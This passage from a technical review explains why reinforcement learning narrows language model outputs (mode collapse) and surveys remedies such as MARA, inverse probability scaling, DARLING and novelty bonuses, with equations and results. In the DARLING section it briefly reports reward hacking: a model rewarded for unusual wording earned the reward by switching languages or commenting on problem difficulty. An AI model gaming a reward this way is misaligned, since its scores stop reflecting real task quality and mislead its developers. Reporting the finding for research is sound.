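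The usual penalty is a reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that minimising it makes methods prone to collapse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also see the standard use of reverse KL as a neglected cause of collapse. They start from the puzzle that training with verifiable rewards improves a model's single answers but often worsens its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to Dymetman, their alternatives to reverse KL significantly improved both.

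GX-Chen and colleagues think the labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL are misleading. The standard illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and forward KL stretches it over both. This happens because one bell curve can't have two peaks. A flexible enough policy can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero.

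There is a second confusion. Using forward KL as the penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), does not mean that training minimises a forward KL to some fixed target. It produces a different best policy,

G_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. (This form applies when the reference model gives at least one top-scoring answer some probability.) If two answers have the same reward, the denominators are equal and the reference ratio again stays as it was.

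If the rewards differ, the choice of penalty does matter. For two answers that the reference model makes equally likely and that earn 1.0 and 0.9, with β = 0.001, solving for Λ gives a probability ratio of about 200 to 1, compared with e¹⁰⁰ to 1 under the usual penalty. A reader of a hundred samples would still probably miss the second answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, conference version) says that the penalty shapes both the target and the way training approaches it.

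Dymetman recommends exploring a more direct use of forward KL, which is to minimise the divergence from the filtered model to the policy. This rewards the policy for covering all the correct answers. But when the policy is limited, covering them all can mean giving many wrong answers too. In the three-symbol example, the handicapped policy that did best by this measure was correct only 39% of the time, only slightly above the reference model's 35%. The filtered model also keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for correct answers, so a policy that matched it perfectly would propose "always 1" 2,000 times as often as digit reversal.

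### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

The ratio formula also suggests a remedy. If rare correct answers lose out because the reference model made them rare, a slightly higher reward can cancel the handicap exactly. GX-Chen and colleagues call this mode-anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. In each batch of sampled answers, it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ for what counts as a good answer.
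2. Among the good answers in the batch, find the one that the reference model makes most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with R(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train as usual.

Putting the new reward into the formula for G makes π_ref(y) cancel, so every good answer has the same target probability. In the number-machine example with β = 0.01, "always 1" is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. Division gets 1 + 0.01 · log 20 ≈ 1.03, and digit reversal gets 1 + 0.01 · log 2,000 ≈ 1.08. These small changes are enough to give each of the three rules a third of the probability.

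In the 1-or-2 task, many runs with MARA learned to write the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness. Results on harder tasks were more mixed. For creative writing and open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B using a model that scores answers, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard training algorithms.

| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding diversity |
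|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA gave the best scores and the most distinct answers, but the standard error on each count of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows much of a gain. Embedding diversity uses a separate language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then measures how far apart the answers are in meaning. All four trained versions did worse on this measure than the untrained model, and the reverse version of MARA did worst.

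The third test used a model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, similarity to known drugs, and whether a chemist could make the molecule. Each method could score up to 10,000 molecules. In the main comparison, on the first of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 different molecules with a reward above 0.8, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, REINVENT. Across both tasks, two reward thresholds and three settings of a tuning parameter, MARA found more molecules in 9 of 12 comparisons.

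MARA did not clearly improve the structural variety of those molecules. On a measure that counts how many molecules in a set all differ substantially from one another, it did better in four of the 12 comparisons, worse in six and the same in two. GX-Chen and colleagues note that MARA does not directly optimize for this kind of variety.

The formula helps explain the pattern because MARA's target gives equal probability to every good text, not to every good explanation. If a model could phrase "always 1" in a thousand ways and digit reversal in ten, a model trained perfectly with MARA would still propose "always 1" a hundred times as often. Another drawback is that the threshold gives an excellent answer the same target probability as one that barely passes. For rival explanations, it would be better to apply the correction to groups of texts that imply the same predictions, which requires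 a way to recognise those groups.

### Separating a stuck search from a collapsed optimum

A model can keep giving the same answer because training is stuck in a local optimum or because the objective's best policy is itself collapsed. Comparing scores on the training objective distinguishes the two. If a more varied policy would score higher than the collapsed one, the search failed to find it, but if the collapsed policy scores higher, the search worked and the collapse comes from the objective.

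Take two answers, a β of 0.001, and a reference model that never writes anything else:

| Rewards | Reference split | Score if always the first answer | Score of an even split | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.9 | 50:50 | 0.9993 | 0.9500 | almost always the first |
| 1 and 1 | 50:50 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 | 50:50 |
| 1 and 1 | 99:1 | 0.99999 | 0.9984 | 99:1 |

With rewards of 1 and 0.9, better exploration doesn't help. It may find the second answer more often, but training will remove it again. Better exploration also doesn't help if the aim is an even split but the rewards are equal and the reference split is 99:1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* similarly argued in 2022 that, when training on reward alone, the best policy would write only the best text even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The collapse is therefore a separate problem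 from poor exploration.

The robot in the hard maze is the opposite case. The objective correctly scores a robot at the goal higher than one in the dead end, so the failure came from the search. Novelty search got past the dead end by exploring differently.

When 1 and 2 earn equal rewards and the reference model writes them equally often, collapse is a failure of training. The model can write both answers from the start, so the problem isn't that the search never found the second one. During training it stops writing one of them, which barely changes the objective's value.

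Drawing more samples doesn't undo any kind of collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for 512 answers to each of a set of Python problems that have several hundred accepted solutions on average. It produced between one and four different solutions per problem.

A large model has too many possible policies to list and compare, so the practical test is to change one thing at a time. Dymetman's warm start kept the objective and changed only the training path, and the collapse shrank, so the path was at least partly responsible. MARA changes the reward and keeps the sampling method. Its success in the 1-or-2 task shows that a different objective can prevent the collapse, but not that the old objective caused it. In ordinary training, both numbers receive a reward of exactly 1 and the penalty starts at zero, so nothing initially counteracts an early lead by either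 number. With MARA, the less familiar number receives a slightly higher reward from the first step, which also counteracts an early lead.

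## How repeated reward for a common answer crowds out rare ones

In the 1-or-2 task, a policy that always writes 1 scores no better than one that writes 1 and 2 equally often, yet training usually ends with a policy that writes only one number. This happens partly because most of a model's reward comes from the answers it already gives most often, so those answers get the largest updates.

### One step of training

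A language model gives every option a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. If r_i is the reward for answer i and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, differentiating r̄ with respect to z_i gives

change in z_i = step size · π_i · (r_i − r̄).

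The term in brackets is the advantage, or how much better than average the answer is. The factor π_i appears because the policy receives the reward for an answer only as often as it gives that answer.

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has the remaining 0.2. The average reward is 0.8. With a step size of 1, one exact update does this:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
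|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 60% | 0.2 | +0.12 | 64.1% |
| B (correct) | 20% | 0.2 | +0.04 | 19.7% |
| Wrong | 20% | −0.8 | −0.16 | 16.2% |

B is correct and its logit rises, but its probability falls slightly because A's logit rises three times as much.

It might seem that the damage stops once the wrong answer has gone, since both advantages are then zero. But a softmax policy never gives the wrong answer a probability of exactly zero, and the small remainder keeps favouring A. For very small steps, the quantity exp(−z) shrinks at the same rate for every correct answer, so the difference between exp(−z_B) and exp(−z_A) stays constant. A's logit can grow forever, while B's can't pass a fixed ceiling. Starting from the same probabilities, the policy goes through these stages:

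| Wrong | A | B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| 1% | 90.3% | 8.7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 96.7% | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 95 |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly ten times as many updates, so this part of the collapse is slow. It also depends on an initial lead, because exact updates would keep A and B equal if they started out equal.

### What a batch leaves out

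In practice, training estimates each update from a small batch of sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 0.05 has a 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% chance of being absent from a batch of eight. When it is absent, reinforcing any other correct answer takes probability away from it. It is reinforced more strongly when it does appear, so the average over many batches still matches the exact update. But a run of batches without the answer makes it rarer, and it then appears in even fewer batches.

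What happens when every sampled answer is correct depends on the algorithm. GRPO computes the advantage as

(reward − batch average) / batch standard deviation.

If all eight answers earn 1, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch. Developers often discard such batches. The policy then keeps whatever mixture of correct answers it has reached and does not recover the ones it has lost.

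If the batch's average reward isn't subtracted, the policy keeps changing even when every answer it gives is correct. Suppose it gives A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, and both are correct. Drawing A raises A's logit by 0.25 and lowers B's by the same amount, while drawing B raises B's logit by 0.75 and lowers A's by the same amount. These changes cancel on average, but the probabilities wander over any actual sequence of draws, and the more one answer dominates, the less often the other is drawn and can recover.

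In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) proved that under such updates the policy's expected distance from an even spread over correct choices never shrinks. They also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to find paths through a graph with 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on its training problems and stayed there, but the number of different correct paths it gave in 100 attempts kept falling until it gave only one per problem. A KL penalty kept more paths but limited accuracy.

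### A plateau that looks like a local optimum

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of entropy in reward training as leading to premature convergence on local optima. It can look that way, especially when the common answer is slightly worse than the rare one. Suppose the common answer, A, earns 0.9 and has a probability of 0.6, the rare answer, B, earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1, and the rest are wrong answers that earn 0. The average reward is 0.64, so A's logit rises by 0.156 and B's by only 0.036, which widens the worse answer's lead.

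Once A has 99.9% of the probability and B has 0.1%, the policy is on a plateau and improves very slowly. Any small shift towards B would still raise the average reward, whereas the robot in the dead end has to accept a lower score before it can do better. But the exact update raises B's logit by only about 0.0001, and fewer than 1 in 100 batches of eight contain B.

When A and B earn the same reward, shifting probability between them doesn't change the average reward, so a policy that has collapsed onto A is a global optimum. To bring B back, training needs either an update that gives B more weight when it appears or an objective that scores a mixture of A and B higher than A alone.

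### Unlimited updates from one kind of reward

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, argue that ordinary updates let one kind of event reinforce a model without limit. In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each reward with an estimate of the usual reward at that point. Turner and Einhorn's simplified version resets this estimate to the latest reward after every attempt. Each "party" therefore lowers the estimate to 0.5, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds it and "wedding" is reinforced again.

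Their alternative compares the reward with an estimate for the particular completion that the model chose. They call it action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. Once the model has learned that "wedding" earns 1, another "wedding" that earns 1 changes nothing. The two methods start from equal probabilities and see the same four attempts:

| Attempt | Usual advantage | Probability of "wedding" | ACTDE advantage | Probability of "wedding" |
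|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| party | −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0 | 82% | 0 | 62% |
| wedding | 0.5 | 88% | 0 | 62% |

The usual method continues towards 100%, while ACTDE stops at 62%. In this simple setting, ACTDE adds each answer's reward to its starting logit only once, so the final policy is proportional to π_start · exp(reward). This policy is optimal under a KL penalty with β = 1, so two answers that earn the same reward keep their starting probability ratio. ACTDE adds nothing to the logit of an answer that the model never tries.

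In the neural network experiment, a tiny transformer played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperating or defecting, against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned to alternate, which was the best strategy. ACTDE kept a mixed strategy, but its results varied between trials and with details of the implementation. Over 10,000 rounds of training, the strategy drifted slowly, perhaps towards choosing both moves equally often. Turner and Einhorn lean towards that reading and say it would be disappointing, since a policy that always ends up uniform has learned nothing from the rewards.

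Commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the jumping estimate comes from the learning rate, which the example sets so high that each update discards all earlier rewards, and that the standard explanation for collapse is too little exploration. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a fixed learning rate. The exact update rule suggests that both sides were partly right. Even with a perfect estimate of the average and adequate exploration, "wedding" has a positive advantage and "party" a negative one as long as both have some probability, so the logits separate without limit.

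Other commenters pointed out that collapse is sometimes the goal. A warehouse robot should put boxes on shelves and never injure a worker, so a policy that keeps a little probability on every action would be dangerous. A remedy for collapse among rival explanations should therefore spread probability over the explanations that fit and still drive the others towards zero.

Wang and colleagues got closer to this with Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each choice. In theory, every valid next step in their graph ends up with the same logit, however common it was at the start. But this required checking each step separately. When they rewarded only complete correct paths, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

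### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), traces collapse to the factor π_i in the update. Their theorem compares two outcomes, i and j, with probabilities p and advantages a:

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j.

When two outcomes have equal positive advantages, the more common one becomes increasingly likely relative to the other. The theorem assumes a softmax policy with a separate logit for each outcome, rewards that depend only on the final outcome, and exact updates in infinitely small steps. A real language model shares its parameters among all answers, so reinforcing one answer may also raise or lower the probability of another.

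Regularization can prevent collapse, although Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or regularization. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus adds terms to the objective, so the equation no longer describes the whole update. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a choice among several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, both GRPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE collapsed onto one good option. With the penalty, REINFORCE kept the good options in their original proportions.

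The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome. The average change in a logit then becomes

change in z_i = step size · (r_i − p_i · R),

where R is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. For the two correct answers at 0.6 and 0.2 and the wrong one at 0.2, R is 2 and the changes are −0.2, +0.6 and −0.4. The common correct answer now loses ground to the rare one. The changes stop when p_i = r_i / R, which here means half the probability for each correct answer and none for the wrong one.

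For a language model, the method estimates p from the batch. If A appears five times in a batch of eight, B once and wrong answers twice, each A gets a reward of 1 ÷ (5/8) = 1.6 and B gets 1 ÷ (1/8) = 8. The batch average is 2, so even the correct A's have a negative advantage. But the estimate for an answer that appears can't fall below 1/8, and the method can't reinforce an answer that is absent from the batch. An answer with a true probability of 0.001 gets a reward of 8 when it appears once, instead of the 1,000 it would get if p were known exactly.

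The method also requires a way to tell when two texts give the same answer. On HypoSpace, a program converts each response to a graph, a block structure or a logical formula before counting. This avoids a weakness of MARA, which boosts each rare text separately even when many texts express the same explanation.

Sinha and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a small open model, on some HypoSpace puzzles and tested it on others. The reward was 1 for any valid hypothesis. They compared their method with GRPO and with FlowRL, which aims to match the distribution of rewards, and drew samples in parallel to measure recovery:

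| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

This is the most direct evidence so far that changing the reward can help a model find more of an admissible set. But the table has no row for the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much of the narrowness came from GRPO and how much was there before training. The gain also depends on the settings. Across 15 combinations of batch size and a floor on the estimated probability, recovery of causal graphs ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the main comparison uses the best combination. With batches of four, the method barely beat GRPO.

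A small grid experiment isolates the mechanism better. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, then went almost entirely to the one with 35 paths, despite an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy reached the two about equally often, but it still settled on a few paths to each because the scaling accounts only for outcomes.

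In a task to design drug-like molecules, the method found 7,371 different molecules with a reward above 0.8, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. On a harder task that restricted the chemical reactions, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. Some of the molecules counted as different may be close variants of one another.

Sharing probability in proportion to reward favors bad answers when there are many of them and each earns a little. If one good explanation earns 1 and 1,000 poor ones earn 0.01 each, the poor ones together earn 10 and get 91% of the probability. Setting the reward to exactly 0 for explanations that don't fit avoids this problem.

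### Entropy and covariance

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out what the same update does to entropy. For a small step in a simple softmax policy,

change in entropy ≈ −step size · Cov(log π, π · advantage).

The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to get larger logit increases. In the example with A and B, it is about 0.047, and the actual drop in entropy is 0.051. If a rare answer has a high advantage and common answers don't, the covariance can be negative, in which case entropy rises.

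Across 11 models trained without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the improvement in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation

accuracy = −a · exp(entropy) + b,

which implies a ceiling of b − a when entropy runs out. They concluded that models trade entropy for accuracy.

A few tokens (words or pieces of words) accounted for much of the covariance. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 across all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore limited updates only on such tokens, either by ignoring a few of them (Clip-Cov) or by penalizing large changes to their probabilities (KL-Cov). KL-Cov raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 38.6 to 40.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for one with 32 billion. An ordinary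 entropy bonus was hard to tune. It did little when small, made entropy rise sharply when large, and did not improve accuracy at the one setting that kept entropy stable.

Later work suggests that a model does not always have to lose entropy to gain accuracy. Jin and colleagues used an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on a mathematics competition kept rising while entropy stayed near that level, and final accuracy was higher than in the run whose entropy collapsed.

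Part of the loss of diversity also comes from clipping, a limit in PPO and GRPO that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 0.60 can therefore rise to 0.72 before the limit applies, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy no longer collapsed. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower limit reduced it.

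Entropy does not reliably predict accuracy. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the GTPO method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. In one run with Clip-Cov, which is meant to protect entropy, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as the model's answers grew to the length limit.

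### Narrowing before any reward

The update rule shows how rewards can narrow a model, but not that they are the main cause of the narrowing users see. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its title. But OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* notes how easily an attractive hypothesis came to be treated as established fact, much as Chamberlin had warned. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

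The two methods are less distinct than they sound, because training a model on its top-rated answers is close to rewarding those answers. The training examples for text-davinci-002 included the model's own answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Wang and colleagues proved that, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones and no KL penalty, a policy-gradient update has the same loss as supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just produced.

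But fine-tuning on other people's examples narrows models too. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 4 or 32 attempts (pass@4 and pass@32) peaked early and then fell. This can happen because pass@k depends on how accuracy is spread over problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has an average pass@4 of 94%. If it learns to solve one problem every time but the other only 10% of the time, its single-attempt accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but its pass@4 falls to 67%.

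In samples of 100 solutions per problem, the models increasingly repeated one line of reasoning as well as one answer. According to the workshop version of the paper, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), later reinforcement learning did not restore the lost pass@k. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late version of the model recovered almost all of it and improved single-attempt accuracy.

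*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained with rewards to the versions they started from, using 5 and 10 attempts per problem, and found no consistent collapse in diversity. Some of those starting versions had already been trained on another model's solutions, so their answers may have narrowed before the reward training. Pass@k can also rise even if a model loses several of its correct methods, because only one of the k attempts has to be correct.

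Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the stages directly using Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from each stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured differences in meaning. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then rewards. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to rewards. The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity:

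| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On average, rewards caused little of the loss in diversity, but there were exceptions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity during the reward stage. RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it remained less accurate, answering 50% to 61% of those problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think.

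Losing wrong answers also reduces diversity, but that loss is harmless, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. Between 57% and 64% of the loss remained on mathematics problems, 83% on following precise instructions, and less than 10% on one set of programming problems. On GSM8K, the base model gave only about 1.7 different kinds of correct answer per problem, so there was little variety to lose.

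These results don't fully rule out rewards as a cause. Think was trained on about 2.3 million solutions written by two other models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with rewards. Think could have picked up DeepSeek-R1's preferences by imitating its solutions. Karouzos and colleagues blame the small number of teacher models and recommend using several with different training, but they compared existing models and did not vary only the number of teachers.

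The order of the training stages matters to someone who wants rival explanations. The reference model in reward training has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning, so a KL penalty preserves any narrowing that fine-tuning caused.

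## Paying a reasoning model for different correct solutions

If reward training favours correct answers that are already common, an obvious remedy is to give uncommon ones extra reward. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and the harm from narrowing can be measured. After training, a model may solve more problems on the first attempt but fail on problems it used to solve occasionally.

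### Better at one attempt, worse at a hundred

To estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all such choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20%. Of the 252 ways to choose five answers, 56 miss both correct ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

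Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found that standard GRPO training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k when k was small and lowered it when k was large, making the model better for someone who asks once but worse for someone who can check hundreds of answers. This crossover doesn't always happen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that GRPO raised a smaller model's average pass@128 on four mathematics competitions from 50.2% to 53.4%. On the hardest competition, though, pass@128 fell from 27.1% to 26.7% while pass@1 rose from 1.3% to 7.1%.

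The loss of diversity begins during training. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) counted how many training problems a model had solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with drawing the same number of answers from the model as it was before this training. The model in training had solved more problems at first, but later fewer. GRPO makes no update on a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, so if training on one problem did not affect others, it could not make the model worse at unsolved problems. But the model also gave fewer different answers to problems it had never solved. Song and colleagues conclude that the narrowing learned on solved problems carries over to unsolved ones.

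### Different from the rest of the batch

One way to reward variety is to compare the answers in a batch with one another. Li and colleagues call their version DARLING. A classifier decides whether two solutions are essentially the same, and the reward is

reward = correctness × (other answers in the batch of a different kind) / (n − 1).

Suppose all eight answers in a batch are correct, but seven use the same method and one uses another. Each of the seven gets a reward of 1/7, and the eighth gets 1. The average reward is 0.25, so each common solution has an advantage of −0.11 and the rare one has +0.75. GRPO would give all eight the same reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the batch.

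To build the classifier for mathematics, Li and colleagues had a large language model label pairs of solutions as equivalent or not, then trained a smaller one on the labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems and drew 256 answers to each test problem. These are averages over the four competitions:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
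| Correctness × unusual four-word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

For a model with 14 billion parameters, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 points at pass@128. In the third row, where the reward depended on wording, the model often earned it by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 fell below GRPO's.

Tuyls and colleagues do without a classifier. As a language model processes an answer, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. They average these lists into one vector h per answer and add a bonus to the reward:

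reward = correctness + β · hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + the sum of hⱼhⱼᵀ over the batch.

The bonus is large when h points in a direction that few other answers share. In the simplest case, every vector has length 1 and any two are either identical or at right angles. An answer that appears m times in the batch then gets a bonus of 1/(m + λ). With a small λ, three copies of one answer get about 1/3 each and a lone answer gets about 1. Inverse probability scaling also weights answers in inverse proportion to their frequency, but it needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

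They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on school problems (GSM8K), harder competition-style problems (MATH) and a difficult competition (AIME 2024). Across the three tests, the model trained with the bonus needed 3.2 to 13.4 times fewer samples to match the pass@256 of the model trained with GRPO. On AIME, it needed 80 samples instead of 256. Its pass@k for large k no longer fell below the untrained model's, but its pass@k for small k dropped slightly.

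They also tested the measure without training, by using it to choose which sampled answers to check. For a model with 14 billion parameters, checking the most varied answers first was over 50% more efficient than checking at random on four of the tasks. For proteins, where a real check needs laboratory work, they used computer predictions instead, and the measure cut the average number of checks before a plausible sequence from 240 to 7. But it either didn't help the weakest models or made them worse. It also didn't help at high sampling temperatures, probably because incoherent answers have unusual hidden states too.

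### Different from what came before

A batch has no memory, so a model could cycle through the same few answers forever and still look varied each time. Song and colleagues therefore count how often the model has given each final answer during training. If it has given answer a to a problem N times, the bonus is

b = min(1, 1/√N).

An answer earns 1 the first time the model gives it, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth time. Counting answers is practical because the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. Song and colleagues apply the update only to the reasoning, not to the final answer, to stop a model from attaching an unusual number to its usual reasoning.

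Each of these problems has one correct answer. Once a model has found it, N soon grows large and most of the bonus goes to wrong answers. The bonus is useful only before then, when it pushes the model to try other answers. In the experiments, it helped models solve more of the training problems but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that revisiting wrong answers hurts performance on new problems.

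They tried two main changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gains until its fourth appearance and loses afterwards. The second drops the history and penalizes an answer for each copy of it in the current batch. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, averaged over three runs, for two models and two sets of training problems:

| Training | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, DAPO | Qwen 7B, MATH | Qwen 7B, DAPO |
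|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 / 39.5 | 19.6 / 36.2 | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.9 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus | 23.3 / 42.5 | 20.8 / 38.8 | 37.2 / 58.2 | 39.2 / 58.0 |
| Count bonus minus constant | 22.8 / 41.7 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 41.9 / 58.9 |
| Penalty for copies in the batch | 23.8 / 42.6 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The penalty for copies gave the best final pass@32 in all four columns. But when each method was measured at its best checkpoint, the penalty's pass@32 was within half a point of GRPO's in every column, and GRPO's was higher in two. Much of the benefit therefore came from slowing a later decline in pass@32, which stopping early would also have limited.

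The starting model offers a standard of comparison that doesn't move at all. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, freeze a copy of the model before reward training and measure how surprising each correct solution is to it. A token's surprise is −log of the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Solutions could run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them routine, so average surprise hardly differed between solutions to the same problem. Maniparambil and colleagues use only the 100 most surprising tokens, which made the differences roughly ten times larger. Then

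reward = usual reward + 0.1 · z, for correct solutions only,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a solution's surprise exceeds the average for correct solutions to that problem, limited to ±2. If three correct solutions have surprises of 5.0, 5.0 and 5.6, the average is 5.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The first two lose 0.07 and the third gains 0.14.

They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of logic puzzle, and tested it on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, pass@32 was 23% before reward training, 29% after ordinary reward training and 36% with the bonus. Pass@1 rose only slightly, from 2.8% without the bonus to 3.2% with it. Ordinary reward training widened the range of problems the model could solve here, which is another exception to the crossover.

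The seven-point gain may be due to chance. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other did not, and the other solved 9 that it did not. If either model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would happen about 23% of the time. The bonus raised pass@32 by 1.3 points on one easier mathematics test and lowered it by 2.0 points on another. On one of the four puzzle types, Bridges, accuracy was 79.5% with ordinary training and 46.0% with the bonus, although two of the other three types improved.

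The bonus changed how the model reasoned. Ordinary training cut the number of tentative hypotheses per solution from 2.0 to 0.6 and the number of times the model abandoned a line of reasoning from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, these figures were 1.2 and 0.41. But there is little evidence linking this change to the extra successes. On the 16 problems that only the model trained with the bonus solved, just 3 of its 24 correct solutions contained the patterns that Maniparambil and colleagues used as signs of changing course.

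Maniparambil and colleagues had chosen the novelty bonus after smaller pilot runs with two puzzles and shorter solutions. An ordinary entropy bonus matched it at 28% in the pilots, but peaked early and then got worse. Two variants that added entropy to the advantage reached only 17% and 14%. Maniparambil and colleagues report that these collapsed below the baseline, but that baseline, 29%, comes from the full-scale run. It is fairer to compare the variants with the 28% from the pilots, and they still did badly by that measure.

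### A strange wrong answer and a common right one

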